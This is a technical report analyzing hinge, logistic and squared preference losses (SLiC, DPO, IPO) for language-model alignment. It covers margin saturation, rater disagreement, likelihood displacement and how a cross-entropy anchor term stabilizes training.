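|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 220 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 277 |
| 0.002 | 500 | 0 |

A single tolerance is only a rough proxy for the length of training, and it makes the hinge loss look better than it should at small $\beta$. A real run would probably end long before a pair had moved 500 nats.

Kruzhilov's experiments show the predicted rise and fall for DPO. With plain gradient descent on Qwen3-4B, the KL divergence from the reference was 0.83 nats per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, and it barely changed when $\beta$ was very small. The size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. Optimizers such as AdamW partly hide this effect because they rescale each update by the recent size of the gradient.

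The loss depends only on the product $\beta\rho$, so its value is a poor guide to how far a pair has moved. A hinge loss of 0.5 corresponds to a $\rho$ of 5 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 nats at $\beta = 0.01$. Kruzhilov found that two DPO runs, with $\beta$ at 0.01 and 0.02, had nearly identical validation losses, although their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three.

Tracking saturation directly is more informative. For a hinge, this means counting the pairs that have passed the target. For the logistic loss, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) computes the push for each held-out pair and then averages. Averaging the margins first gives a different answer because the push isn't a linear function of the margin. If one pair is at $\beta\rho = 0$ and another at 10, their average push is $0.25\beta$, but the push at their average, $\beta\rho = 5$, is only $0.007\beta$.

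### Training with most pairs below the target

When every pair in a batch is below the target, the hinge gives them all the same weight. In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show that, for classifiers that learn to score positive examples above negative ones, the hinge update then reduces to the difference between an average over the positive examples and an average over the negative examples.

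With preference pairs, the model then raises the likelihood of every better response and lowers that of every worse one, regardless of which $y^+$ is paired with which $y^-$ or how large the gap between them is. The comparison within each pair affects training only when some pairs have saturated and others haven't.

Chen and colleagues recommend the squared hinge, $\max(0, 1 - \beta\rho)^2$ in the notation used here. Its gradient grows with the distance below the target and is zero above it. Their experiments with image and text classifiers support this choice, but the benefit may be smaller for preference training with a reference model. The squared hinge helps most when some pairs start badly misranked, and on the log-ratio margin every pair starts at zero. On the plain margin of the original SLiC loss, $y^+$ can start many nats behind, so their results are more likely to apply.

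Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue for larger targets. They prove that minimizing a loss such as the logistic doesn't guarantee that a neural network ranks pairs correctly. Some pairs of responses are so similar that every model in the class scores them almost equally, so a model that puts such a pair in the wrong order can still have nearly the lowest attainable loss on it. To fix this, they subtract a margin $\gamma$ from $\beta\rho$ inside the loss.

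For the hinge, this changes less than it might seem:

$$\max(0,\ 1 + \gamma - \beta\rho) = (1+\gamma)\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\beta}{1+\gamma}\,\rho\right)$$

The target moves from $1/\beta$ to $(1+\gamma)/\beta$, but the push stays at $\beta$. A developer could get the same result by lowering $\beta$ and raising the learning rate.

Mohri and Zhong also analyze models that can't reach the target. Suppose the largest achievable $\beta\rho$ is half of what the loss requires. The best model's hinge loss is then half its value at a margin of zero, its squared hinge loss is a quarter, and its cubic hinge loss is an eighth. A smaller fraction gives a tighter guarantee on ranking errors, so losses that grow steeply below the target do better in this analysis.

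In the SA-DPO paper's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, 58.0% of test pairs reached a chosen target under DPO, 63.0% under SimPO, and 72.3% under SA-DPO. SimPO is a variant with a built-in margin and no reference model, and SA-DPO requires a smaller margin when two responses are similar in meaning. None of these runs used a hinge, but they suggest that a demanding target can leave a large share of pairs unsaturated.

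Zhao and colleagues' 2022 margin loss also varied the target from pair to pair, but it did no better than a fixed target. Mohri and Zhong's theorems concern ranking accuracy, not how far the model drifts from the reference. A larger margin strengthens their guarantee but also requires the model to drift further.

### When raters disagree

So far each pair has had one correct order. Now suppose that a share $\eta$ of raters prefers $y^+$ and the rest prefer $y^-$. The average loss for the pair is

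$$\eta\, f(\beta\rho) + (1 - \eta)\, f(-\beta\rho)$$

and the best margin is the value of $\rho$ that minimizes it.

For the hinge, take $\eta$ strictly between one half and one. While $\beta\rho$ is between −1 and 1, the majority's labels push the margin up with strength $\eta\beta$ and the minority's push it down with strength $(1-\eta)\beta$, so the margin rises. Once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1, only the minority's push remains. The average loss therefore has its minimum at the kink, $\rho = 1/\beta$, for every $\eta$ in this range.

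For the logistic loss, the two pushes balance when $\eta/(1 + e^{\beta\rho}) = (1-\eta)/(1 + e^{-\beta\rho})$, which gives $\rho = \log(\eta/(1-\eta))/\beta$. For the squared loss, they balance when $\eta(1 - \beta\rho) = (1-\eta)(1 + \beta\rho)$, which gives $\rho = (2\eta - 1)/\beta$. Agarwal and colleagues give the same two solutions for $\beta = 1$.

The best margins, in multiples of $1/\beta$, are:

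| Share preferring $y^+$ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 or more | No limit | 1 |

The hinge thus has the same target for a narrow majority as for a near-unanimous one. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the logistic column gives the true reward differences, and the hinge overstates preferences held by fewer than about 73% of raters and caps stronger ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target shift for a 60–40 split is 4 nats under the logistic loss and 10 under the hinge.

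This matters little if only the order counts, as in the 2022 version of SLiC, because the margin that minimizes the expected hinge loss is positive whenever a majority prefers $y^+$. But if $\beta\rho$ is supposed to represent a difference in reward, as in DPO, the hinge loss can't recover it.

Under the hinge loss, the gradient on a saturated pair is therefore zero only when all the pair's labels agree. If the data also contain the opposite label, its loss term pushes the margin back towards $1/\beta$ with strength $(1-\eta)\beta$.

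*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) likewise classifies the three losses as different objectives. An algorithm called Opal reduced ten of 33 methods to the same canonical form as DPO, while IPO and SLiC-HF each had a different one. But Opal's rules require the loss to be a strictly monotone function of the margin. Neither the hinge nor the squared loss meets that condition, because past its target the hinge is flat and the squared loss rises again. The table of best margins is firmer evidence that the objectives differ.

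### One label per pair

Preference datasets often have only one label for each pair, so the observed share of labels favoring a given response is always 0 or 1. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately will fit each preference as if it were unanimous. The margin that minimizes the logistic loss is then infinite for every pair.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' main objection to DPO is that its KL penalty becomes weaker as the preferences in the data become more one-sided. If $y^+$ is always preferred to $y^-$, the Bradley-Terry model can fit the data only with an infinite difference in reward between them. DPO's optimal policy then gives $y^-$ a probability of zero, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

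This can happen even when real preferences aren't unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true preference of 80% that looks like 100% in a small sample. With three independent raters, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three choose the more popular response. With one rater, the sample is always unanimous, and 20% of the time the rater chooses the less popular response.

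Azar et al. trace the problem to how DPO converts preferences into rewards. If one response is preferred to another with probability $\eta$, their reward difference under Bradley-Terry is the log-odds $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which has no upper limit. Raising $\eta$ from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO instead maximizes the probability of being preferred, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty always balances a bounded quantity.

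The difference is clearest when the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and one is always preferred. DPO eventually gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at every $\tau$. IPO gives it $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 0.51 at $\tau = 10$, 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$. A log-ratio hinge that starts from the reference model and stops at its target gives it $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which matches IPO when $\beta = 2\tau$.

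With one label per pair, the hinge and the squared loss have the same target, $1/\beta$. The squared loss can represent a weak preference only if the data contain conflicting labels for the same pair, or for pairs that the model can't easily tell apart. IPO's advantage over the hinge here is mostly that it pulls back pairs that have passed the target. Both losses also limit the damage from a wrong label, since neither pushes a pair beyond $1/\beta$ in the wrong direction.

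RLHF with a separate reward model trains on the same one-sided labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it handles them better because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this regularization.

The objection is strongest for a model that can fit each pair independently and train forever. Real language models share parameters across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs partly offset each other. Training also ends after a limited number of steps, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. But the problem also occurs in practice. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the average margin in the last batch was about 73 nats. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this margin implies more than 99.9% agreement, whereas Stiennon and colleagues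 measured about 73% among researchers comparing summaries.

### Is the hinge a strong or a weak regularizer?

Tang and colleagues analyze the regularization of offline losses in two ways, and the hinge comes out very differently in each.

Tang and colleagues first consider the tail of the loss, where $\rho$ is already large. The logistic loss still has a negative slope there, so $\rho$ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. The hinge and squared losses have a zero or positive slope, so $\rho$ stops growing or decreases. They conclude that the hinge and squared losses regularize more strongly at the same $\beta$, and that DPO needs a larger $\beta$ to match them.

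They support this with the classic comparison of logistic regression and support vector machines. When a classifier can separate the two classes perfectly, logistic regression keeps increasing the size of its predictions, while a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin. The parallel is incomplete because a support vector machine also penalizes the size of its weights. The log-ratio hinge has no such penalty, so any model that meets all the targets has zero loss, however far it is from the reference.

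The second argument looks at the start of training. Near $\rho = 0$, a smooth loss is approximately

$$f(\beta\rho) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2$$

The quadratic term is the penalty on $\rho^2$ described in the first section. Completing the square turns the expression into a squared loss with a different coefficient, $\beta' = \beta f''(0)/|f'(0)|$. For the logistic loss, $f'(0) = -1/2$ and $f''(0) = 1/4$, so $\beta' = \beta/2$. Early in training, DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore resembles IPO at $\beta = 0.05$, which has a target of 20 nats.

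For the hinge, $f''(0) = 0$, so $\beta' = 0$. Taken literally, the formula describes a loss with no regularization and an infinitely distant target. Tang and colleagues note that the expansion doesn't work for SLiC, because the hinge isn't smooth. The expansion uses only the loss's value and derivatives at zero, where the hinge is a straight line, so it misses the kink at $1/\beta$ that provides all of the hinge's regularization.

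The two arguments apply to different stages of training. Until a pair's margin reaches $1/\beta$, the hinge loss restrains it less than the other two losses do. After that, the hinge restrains it more than the logistic loss does but less than the squared loss does. The three losses can therefore only be ranked for a given $\beta$ and length of training.

### A guarantee that depends on curvature

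Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound that favors the squared loss. It compares the trained policy $\pi$ with a benchmark $\pi^\star$, the policy that has the best margin for every pair at once. If the average loss of $\pi$ exceeds that of $\pi^\star$ by at most $\epsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}(\pi^\star, \pi)\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^R}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon}{c}$$

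Here $c$ measures the curvature of the loss around the best margins, $R$ is a limit on the size of the margins, and $C$ measures how well the dataset covers the responses that $\pi^\star$ would generate. The bound is on the distance to the benchmark, not on drift from the reference model.

Curvature matters because a nearly flat loss has almost the same value at very different margins. In units of $\beta^2$, the squared loss has a constant curvature of 2, while the logistic loss has a curvature of 0.25 at $\beta\rho = 0$ and 0.007 at $\beta\rho = 5$. As DPO's margins grow, $c$ shrinks and the guarantee weakens.

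The bound is useful for comparing losses but not for predicting actual KL values. The proof assumes that every log-likelihood has magnitude at most $R/4$. The hundred-token example in the first section has a log-likelihood of −69 nats, so $R$ must be at least 276, which makes the factor $e^R$ at least about $10^{120}$.

Agarwal and colleagues discuss the squared hinge, which is curved only below its target. They don't apply the theorem to the plain hinge, which violates their assumptions in three ways.

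One assumption is that $\eta$ determines a single best margin. The hinge loss violates this when $\eta$ is exactly one half or one, because a range of margins is then equally good. For $\eta$ between those values, the best margin is always $1/\beta$, so it can't be used to tell one value of $\eta$ from another.

The theorem also assumes that a single policy can have the best margin for every pair. With three responses A, B and C, the margin of A over C must equal the sum of the margins of A over B and B over C. If a majority but not all of the raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, the best margin under the hinge loss is $1/\beta$ for all three pairs, which is impossible. The squared loss can have the same problem. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, its best margins add up only if A beats C 130% of the time, which is also impossible. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge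 that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley-Terry.

Finally, the theorem requires positive curvature. The hinge is two straight lines, so its curvature is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the derivative the assumption relies on doesn't exist. With mixed labels, the kink still makes the average loss rise on both sides of $1/\beta$, with slopes of $(2\eta - 1)\beta$ below and $(1 - \eta)\beta$ above. A separate proof for the hinge might be able to use this. With one label per pair, however, the slope above the target is zero, so the loss is the same for a margin of $1/\beta$ as for one ten times as large.

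## What a margin leaves unconstrained

The hinge, logistic and squared losses depend only on the difference between the log-likelihoods of the two responses in a pair, so the loss doesn't change if both responses become less likely by the same factor.

Suppose the reference model gives $y^+$ a probability of 0.2, $y^-$ 0.1 and all other responses together 0.7. A model with probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.997 still favors $y^+$ two to one, so its margin is still 0.69 nats. But it almost never writes either response, and the forward KL divergence has risen from zero to 1.13 nats. The same thing can happen to a pair that has reached its target:

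| Model | $y^+$ | $y^-$ | All others | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Both responses 100 times less likely | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0 |
| Target met, pair keeps its total probability | 0.253 | 0.047 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Target met, pair almost abandoned | 0.00253 | 0.00047 | 0.997 | 1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio hinge and the squared loss are zero for both of the last two models. The original SLiC hinge also leaves individual likelihoods unconstrained, because its plain margin is a difference between two log-likelihoods. Only the anchor term in the SLiC loss depends on the likelihood of a single text.

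### Many policies with the same loss

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* puts this in terms of linear algebra. List every possible prompt and response, and write the policy as a long vector of log-ratios, $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each preference then becomes a vector $q_i$ with $+1$ in the position of $y^+$, $-1$ in the position of $y^-$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

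$$\sum_i f\big(\beta\, q_i^\top (\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Stacking the preferences gives a matrix $Q$ with one row per preference and one column per possible response. The summarization dataset in the paper has 92,000 rows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has about $10^{141}$ possible responses of 30 tokens, so $Q$ has far more columns than rows. It therefore has a large null space, so many changes $u$ satisfy $Qu = 0$ and leave the loss unchanged.

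The proof starts from a policy that minimizes the loss and adds a change from the null space that lowers the probability of at least one response in the data. The probabilities no longer sum to one, so a second change assigns the missing probability to responses outside the data. The resulting policy has the same loss, and there are infinitely many such policies.

The paper's example has one prompt, three responses and two contradictory labels. One label prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the other prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and neither includes the third response. If the reference model assigns equal probability to $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. Response probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) therefore both minimize the loss, although the second does so only as a limit because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

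The hinge and squared losses have the same problem even with a single label, because their targets are finite (see the table above). With the contradictory labels, the hinge loss constrains the model even less than DPO does. Its average is flat for all $\rho$ between $-1/\beta$ and $1/\beta$, so even the ratio of $y_1$ to $y_2$ can vary within that range.

This argument identifies the policies that minimize the loss, but it doesn't predict which of them training will reach.

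### A toy tree with one preference

The same paper explores that question with a small simulation. A recurrent neural network chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences, which is like writing a three-token response with a three-token vocabulary. The researchers first fine-tuned the network on three demonstrations, 000, 110 and 222, then trained it on a single preference, for 110 over 000, using DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

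All three losses moved much of the probability to sequences outside the data, and most of that went to a few sequences. With IPO and the hinge loss, the sequences in the preference pair could lose much of their probability. The trends were similar at all three values of $\beta$.

The results were also very noisy. One DPO run at $\beta = 0.1$ seemed to keep a good deal of probability on the preferred sequence, but repeated runs divided the probability differently. The researchers take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. The experiment shows that a log-ratio hinge can fail to keep probability on the preferred response, but the results are too noisy to rank the three losses. The researchers used a single preference to exaggerate how little data real training has.

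### Why the better response can fall

The simplest model, which gives every response its own logit and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax, doesn't have this problem. A training step on a pair raises the logit of $y^+$, lowers that of $y^-$ by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. The log-likelihood of $y^+$ changes in proportion to $1 - \pi(y^+) + \pi(y^-)$, which is never negative. Training with a hinge loss and $\beta = 1$ from the reference model in the first table would stop at about (0.302, 0.056, 0.642), with $y^+$ more likely than before.

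In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so a step that lowers $y^-$ can also lower $y^+$. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ again be the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, $p$ the push defined in the previous section and $\alpha$ the step size. To first order, one step on the pair changes the log-likelihoods by

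$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \alpha p\,\big(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx \alpha p\,\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The margin changes by $\alpha p\,\|g^+ - g^-\|^2$, so a positive push never narrows it. But the better response becomes less likely whenever the inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. Three examples, in units of $\alpha p$, show the possibilities:

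| Length of $g^+$ | Length of $g^-$ | Cosine between them | Change in $y^+$ | Change in $y^-$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −2.6 | +2.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +2.2 |

Yuan and colleagues observed that $g^-$ is often the longer gradient, as in the second row, where both responses become less likely. When they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with DPO, the log-likelihoods of both the preferred and rejected summaries tended to decline. With the original SLiC loss, including its anchor term, the likelihood of the preferred summaries rose.

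The choice between hinge, logistic and squared losses affects only $p$, which multiplies both changes. As long as $p$ is positive, the loss determines how much the likelihood of $y^+$ changes in a step, while the network and the data determine whether it rises or falls. Once the margin passes the squared loss's target, $p$ becomes negative, which reverses both changes and can restore some of the lost likelihood, whereas the hinge loss sets $p$ to zero past its target.

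Text shared by the two responses is one source of large inner products. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with the same word, as in "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct response became less likely, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer.

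The gradients for individual tokens explain this. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, so training could easily separate the two words. But those for the identical words that followed were strongly aligned, with some cosines close to 1. Training pushes the probability of these identical words up in one response and down in the other, in nearly the same context. According to Yuan and colleagues' analysis, the downward push outweighs the upward one if the model already gives the words a higher probability in the preferred response.

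### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. The paper calls this displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiments used one prompt, which asked the model to say in one token whether it agreed with a statement. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers trained three models with DPO to prefer one answer to another. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

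| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah", "yes" |

The largest fall, in the first row, was harmless because the model switched to variants such as a lowercase "yes". In the other three rows, some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues got similar results with IPO, and with models trained without the fine-tuning.

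These answers had no shared ending, so displacement must also have another cause. A model computes each token's logit as the inner product of a hidden state, which summarizes the prompt, and that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels most of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

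Suppose "No" has the vector (−1, 0.2), "Never" (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" (1, 0.2), where the first number represents agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 0.2), which points toward agreement because "Never" disagrees more strongly. Adding this vector to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −0.46, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +0.54. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows as intended, but only the logit of "Yes" rises.

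Razin and colleagues also prove that the preferred answer never becomes less likely when answers are one token long and the hidden state is fixed. Their analysis of a changing hidden state covers the SLiC hinge without an anchor term, except at its kink and for pairs that already meet the margin. Their experiments used DPO and IPO, so the evidence that this hinge displaces likelihood in language models is theoretical.

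For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, and the groups differed in score. Preferred responses lost more likelihood in groups with higher scores and became more likely in low-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two responses did not predict displacement. Shared wording therefore matters in controlled cases like the sentiment labels, but it predicts displacement poorly in ordinary preference data.

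Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The training instead lowered the model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

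*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to hurt performance on math and reasoning, and notes that few responses to such problems are correct. Any probability that a correct solution loses will therefore usually go to a wrong one.

### How large the falls are

Displacement is common with DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that both probabilities also fall on held-out test data. *ACPO* (2026) finds that in a vision-language model, the likelihood of preferred responses rises briefly and then steadily falls.

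*Gradient-Gated DPO* also measures what happens to unrelated responses. The table shows average changes in nats for Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. Gate-DPO, the paper's method, weakens the push against $y^-$ once that response is improbable.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
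| DPO after extended fine-tuning | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The last three methods widened the margin by almost the same amount, but the change in the log-likelihood of the preferred responses ranged from −12.20 to +1.17 nats. A fall of 11.90 nats makes a response about 150,000 times less likely. Under DPO, the unrelated responses fell even further, while the log-likelihood of the model's top-ranked output rose by 5.85 nats. Probability therefore became concentrated on the outputs that were already most likely, a pattern known as the squeezing effect. IPO did much better than DPO, but the experiment did not include a hinge loss.

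Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, found that DPO and IPO both frequently lowered the likelihood of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one on the larger Pythia-2.8B. To test whether preventing this improves the model, they rescaled the gradients of the two responses so that the likelihood of $y^-$ falls without lowering that of $y^+$. On Mistral-7B, this raised DPO's average benchmark score from 24.3 to 36.4, but mostly by avoiding a collapse in the unmodified run, which had fallen to roughly the level of guessing on two multiple-choice tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO had worked, the gain was only 0.5 points.

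### When a fall is expected

*From r to Q\** (2024) argues that preferred responses should become less likely under DPO. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so these responses resemble its own samples. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the negative of the forward KL divergence, so it is negative once the model has changed at all. The log-likelihood of the preferred responses therefore falls on average by roughly the forward KL divergence, and no training loss can improve the model without causing some of this fall.

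This is exact only if the reference model matches the distribution of preferred responses perfectly. If $P$ is that distribution, the average log-ratio of the preferred responses is $\text{KL}(P, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{KL}(P, \pi_\theta)$. This average can be positive if the reference model fits $P$ badly and training brings the model closer to $P$. The paper's runs with Pythia-2.8B are consistent with this. After fine-tuning, DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses. Without fine-tuning, there was little trend, and the preferred responses stayed more likely than under the reference model. But prior fine-tuning can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues also saw displacement without it.

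*Scaling Laws* compares win rates for DPO, IPO and the log-ratio hinge with the fall in the likelihood of held-out preferred responses, which it uses as an estimate of forward KL. Win rates first improve as the likelihoods fall, then get worse.

One reason may be that a few tokens account for much of the fall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most tokens had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. A response can therefore become thousands of times less likely because of one token, while the rest of the text is nearly as likely as before.

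The forward KL argument explains why the preferred responses lose probability, but not which responses gain it. Whether the drop matters also depends on the data. Yuan and colleagues are most concerned when the preferred response is a good answer in its own right, such as a human demonstration or the output of a stronger model. If both responses are mediocre samples from the model itself, it may be right for both to become less likely.

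### What saturation limits

The hinge's gradient is zero once a pair reaches its target, which limits how long training on that pair can lower the log-probability of its better response. In the second row of the gradient table, $y^+$ loses 0.4 nats for every 2.2 nats of margin gained. If the gradients kept those proportions, a log-ratio hinge with $\beta = 0.1$ would stop after $y^+$ had lost 1.8 nats, and one with $\beta = 0.01$ would stop after it had lost 18 nats.

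The target doesn't set a general limit on the fall, however, because the fall per nat of margin depends on the gradients. If the two gradients point in the same direction and $g^-$ is 10% longer, the same equations show that the log-probability of $y^+$ falls by 10 nats for each nat of margin. Pairs of near-identical responses, such as two refusals, are the most likely to come close to this case.

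Updates from the rest of the data can also change the likelihoods of the responses in a saturated pair. If those updates lower both log-likelihoods by 20 nats, the margin is unchanged, so neither the original hinge nor the log-ratio hinge provides a gradient to raise them again.

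## How the cross-entropy term holds the model in place

The cross-entropy term can counteract a fall in the likelihood of both responses, which the hinge loss doesn't penalize if the gap between their log-likelihoods stays the same. It also continues to train the model after the hinge loss has reached zero. How well this works depends on which texts are used to compute the cross-entropy term.

### The pull on each response

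Take a single prompt and suppose that each response has its own logit, as in the softmax example of the previous section. Let $q$ be the distribution of the anchor texts and $p$ the model's distribution. The anchor term is then $-\lambda \sum_i q_i \log p_i$, and a step of gradient descent moves the logit of response $i$ in proportion to

$$\lambda\,(q_i - p_i)$$

The logit rises if the model gives the response less probability than the anchor distribution does, and falls if the model gives it more. The change shrinks as the two probabilities approach each other, and it is zero for all responses only when $p$ equals $q$. The formula follows from the gradient of a log-softmax. In the single-token case, Yuan and colleagues give this gradient as $1 - p$ for the target token and $-p$ for every other token.

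In the previous section, a reference model with probabilities of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and a trained model with (0.002, 0.001, 0.997) had the same margin, so their hinge loss was the same. If $q$ is the reference distribution and $\lambda = 1$, the anchor term has no effect on the first model. It moves the second model's three logits by +0.198, +0.099 and −0.297 per unit of step size, which restores probability to both responses in the pair.

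A real language model assigns logits to tokens rather than whole responses, so the cross-entropy term acts at every position of the anchor text. If the model gives the three tokens of an anchor text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the upward pulls on their logits are $0.5\lambda$, $0.8\lambda$ and $0.2\lambda$, so the least likely token gets the strongest pull.

### Where the two terms balance

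The SLiC papers don't derive the point where the hinge and the anchor term balance. The calculation below is original to this report and covers only the simplest case, with one prompt, a separate logit for each response, and an anchor distribution $q$ that gives every response some probability.

Let $u$ be the push from the pair's loss, which raises the logit of $y^+$ by $u$ and lowers that of $y^-$ by the same amount. For the hinge on the plain margin, $u$ is 1 below the target and 0 above it. At the optimum, the forces on each logit cancel:

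$$\lambda(q^+ - p^+) + u = 0, \qquad \lambda(q^- - p^-) - u = 0, \qquad \lambda(q_i - p_i) = 0 \text{ for all others}$$

With $t = u/\lambda$, this gives

$$p^+ = q^+ + t, \qquad p^- = q^- - t, \qquad p_i = q_i \text{ for all others}$$

At the optimum, probability has moved from the worse response to the better one, and every other response keeps the probability it has under $q$. This removes the ambiguity described in the previous section, where a model could reach the target margin while giving both responses in the pair almost no probability. The combined loss is convex in the logits, so this optimum is unique.

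Suppose $q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, with $y^+$ first and $y^-$ second, and the target margin is 1 nat. The pair starts in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.41. To reach the target, probability $t$ must move from $y^-$ to $y^+$ so that $0.2 + t = e\,(0.3 - t)$, which gives $t \approx 0.166$ and $p \approx (0.366, 0.134, 0.5)$. Without the anchor term, the hinge would stop at about (0.384, 0.141, 0.475) and take some probability from the third response.

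The weight $\lambda$ doesn't appear in this solution. At the kink, the hinge's push $u$ can take any value between 0 and 1, and the balance requires $u = 0.166\lambda$. In training, the anchor term repeatedly pulls the margin slightly below the target, and the hinge switches on and pushes it back. With small steps, the hinge is active about 17% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.7% of the time at $\lambda = 0.1$. At $\lambda \approx 6$, it is active all the time. For larger $\lambda$, the hinge can't hold the margin at the target, and $t$ falls to $1/\lambda$.

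The logistic loss with $\beta = 1$ has a push of $1/(1 + e^m)$, which equals $p^-/(p^+ + p^-)$. Solving for the balance gives $t = 0.3/(1 + 0.5\lambda)$. For the squared loss $(m-1)^2$, the push is $2(1 - m)$, so the margin settles where $t = 2(1-m)/\lambda$. All three losses act on the plain margin here. Their final margins in nats are:

| $\lambda$ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
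| 0.01 | 1.00 | 5.81 | 1.00 (just below) |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 3.53 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

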